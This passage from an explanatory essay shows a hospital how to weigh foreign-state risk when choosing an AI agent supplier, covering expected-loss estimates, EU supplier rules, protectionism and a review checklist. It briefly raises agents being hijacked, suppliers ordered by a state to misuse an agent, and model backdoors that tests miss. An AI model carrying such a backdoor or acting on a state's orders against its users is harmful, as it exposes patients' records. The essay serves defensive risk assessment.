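Nobody knows whether the chance that a state wants the hospital's records is 2 percent or 0.2 percent. Errors also multiply, so if each of the three estimated chances is too high by a factor of three, the expected loss is too high by a factor of 27. An official who wants a particular answer can easily choose estimates that produce it.

The hospital's managers only have to decide which range is most plausible for the chance of state interest, not the exact figure. With the other numbers in the example fixed, the foreign host is cheapest if that chance is below about 0.9 percent a year, self-hosting is cheapest from there to 3.6 percent, and the domestic host is cheapest above that. People who know the hospital's patients can debate whether it is a 1-in-50 or a 1-in-500 target, whereas a debate about whether China is trustworthy probably won't be resolved.

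If people can't agree on the risk, they can look for an option that does tolerably well whoever is right. Self-hosting costs $155,000 or $200,000, while the foreign host costs $40,000 or $400,000. The foreign host is therefore cheaper only if the lower estimate is right. A cautious hospital could choose self-hosting without settling the dispute.

Anyone who calls a supplier "high-risk" has also guessed at likelihood and harm, so leaving the numbers out wouldn't remove the guesswork. With written figures, colleagues can at least see where they disagree. The managers should write down each estimate and the reason for it before anyone multiplies the estimates together, because this makes it harder to work backwards from a preferred answer.

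### Whether caution protects domestic companies

In June, China told a World Trade Organization meeting that the EU's draft was discriminatory and its "non-technical" criteria were arbitrary, according to *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026) in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. Some European companies also object. *Austrian operators warn of costs, long timelines as certain EU countries move* (2026), from China's state news agency Xinhua, reports that the mobile operator Magenta Telekom opposed excluding manufacturers "solely on the basis of their origin" and wanted clear security requirements and objective certification instead. Magenta cited an industry estimate that replacing the equipment could cost European operators up to €40 billion. Its competitor Drei estimated its own cost at several hundred million euros.

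The operators would have to pay for the replacement, so they also have an interest in the outcome. They are right that origin alone is a poor reason to replace equipment. But certification would mainly assess the equipment's security, and it could reveal little about what a government might order the manufacturer to do next year. The EU's criteria are also less arbitrary than China claimed. For example, anyone can look up whether a country makes companies report software flaws to the state before they publish a fix, as China does. Politics comes in when governments decide which countries to list, and in November it seems to have worked in China's favor.

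Protectionism is still a real danger, because a domestic supplier gains from a rival's exclusion whether or not the security argument is sound. One way to detect it is to check how a rule treats a foreign product that no longer poses the security risk. A rule that bans a foreign company's hosted service but allows its model weights to run on a domestic server matches the risk fairly closely. If officials ban both and can't explain what harm the weights might do, they may be protecting domestic suppliers' sales. Another sign of protectionism is a rule that requires no review of domestic suppliers with the same access.

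The hospital's own calculation is harder to distort in this way because the hospital must assess the domestic host on the same four figures and count its higher fees against it. When the foreign state's interest is low, the domestic host ranks last.

### Whether the replacement is less secure

The formula covers only attacks that a state carries out through the developer. Criminals attack hospitals far more often, so a hospital that rejects an agent because of its developer's government has to check how well the replacement resists criminal attacks.

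In the example, moving from the foreign host to the domestic one saves $160,000 a year on balance. If the domestic agent is easier to hijack, and the chance of a criminal attack that costs $50 million rises from 1 percent a year to 1.5 percent, the expected loss grows by $250,000 a year, which is more than the saving. An increase of about a third of a percentage point would be enough to cancel the saving.

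CAISI's contrasting results for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2 show that a model's resistance to hijacking doesn't depend simply on its developer's nationality, so the hospital should test the models it is considering in the way it would use them. It should examine self-hosting just as carefully, because a hospital without staff to maintain a server may protect its records from a foreign state but leave them open to anyone who reads about an unpatched flaw.

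A new agent is also riskier while people are still learning to use it. The EU's governments seem to accept this for telephone networks. The Commission's draft gave mobile operators at most 36 months to remove high-risk components from key parts of their networks, but the governments want the deadline to take account of the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers from 5G*. The hospital can likewise cut the old agent's access at once and take longer to replace it.

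### Questions to ask, in order

The early questions are cheap to answer and may settle the matter before anyone has to estimate a probability.

1. **Does a law, contract or official order already forbid the product?** If so, the organization can stop here.
2. **Does the job need an agent, and what is the least access that would do?** An ordinary program may be enough.
3. **Who trains, hosts and updates each part, and where do those people work?** A reseller's address doesn't answer this.
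4. **Which states would want this organization's data, or want to disrupt it?** The answer should name what they would gain.
5. **Could one of those states give orders to a maker with power over the agent?** Evidence of past refusals is worth more here than a company's assurances.
6. **For each of the four misuses, what would stop it if the supplier cooperated with the state?** Only limits that the supplier can't remove count.
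7. **What would a successful attack cost, both to the organization and to people who depend on it?**
8. **How do the alternatives compare once the organization includes fees, staff and ordinary criminals?**
9. **How quickly could the organization leave?** RETN's customers had about a month.

Some answers justify a refusal whatever the calculation gives:

- Nobody can establish who hosts the agent or who can change it.
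- A state that clearly wants the organization's data can give the host orders, and the job requires sending that data to the host.
- The agent could cause a loss that the organization could not survive or reverse, such as a patient's death, and no safeguard under the organization's own control would prevent it.
- The work can't stop, and the organization has no tested way to continue without the supplier.

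The organization should set a date for reviewing its decision, perhaps once a year. It should look again sooner if one of these happens:

- Relations with the supplier's home state worsen sharply, as Germany's did with Russia in 2022.
- The organization becomes a more attractive target, for example by winning a defense contract.
- The supplier changes its owner, host or development team, or a new law or court ruling changes what a state can demand of it.
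- A developer in the same country refuses a state's demand, and the outcome becomes public.
- Someone gives the agent new credentials or connects it to another system.
- The supplier replaces the model, or researchers find a kind of backdoor that the earlier tests would have missed.
- A government restricts the product. If it publishes reasons, the organization should check which of them apply to its own setup.
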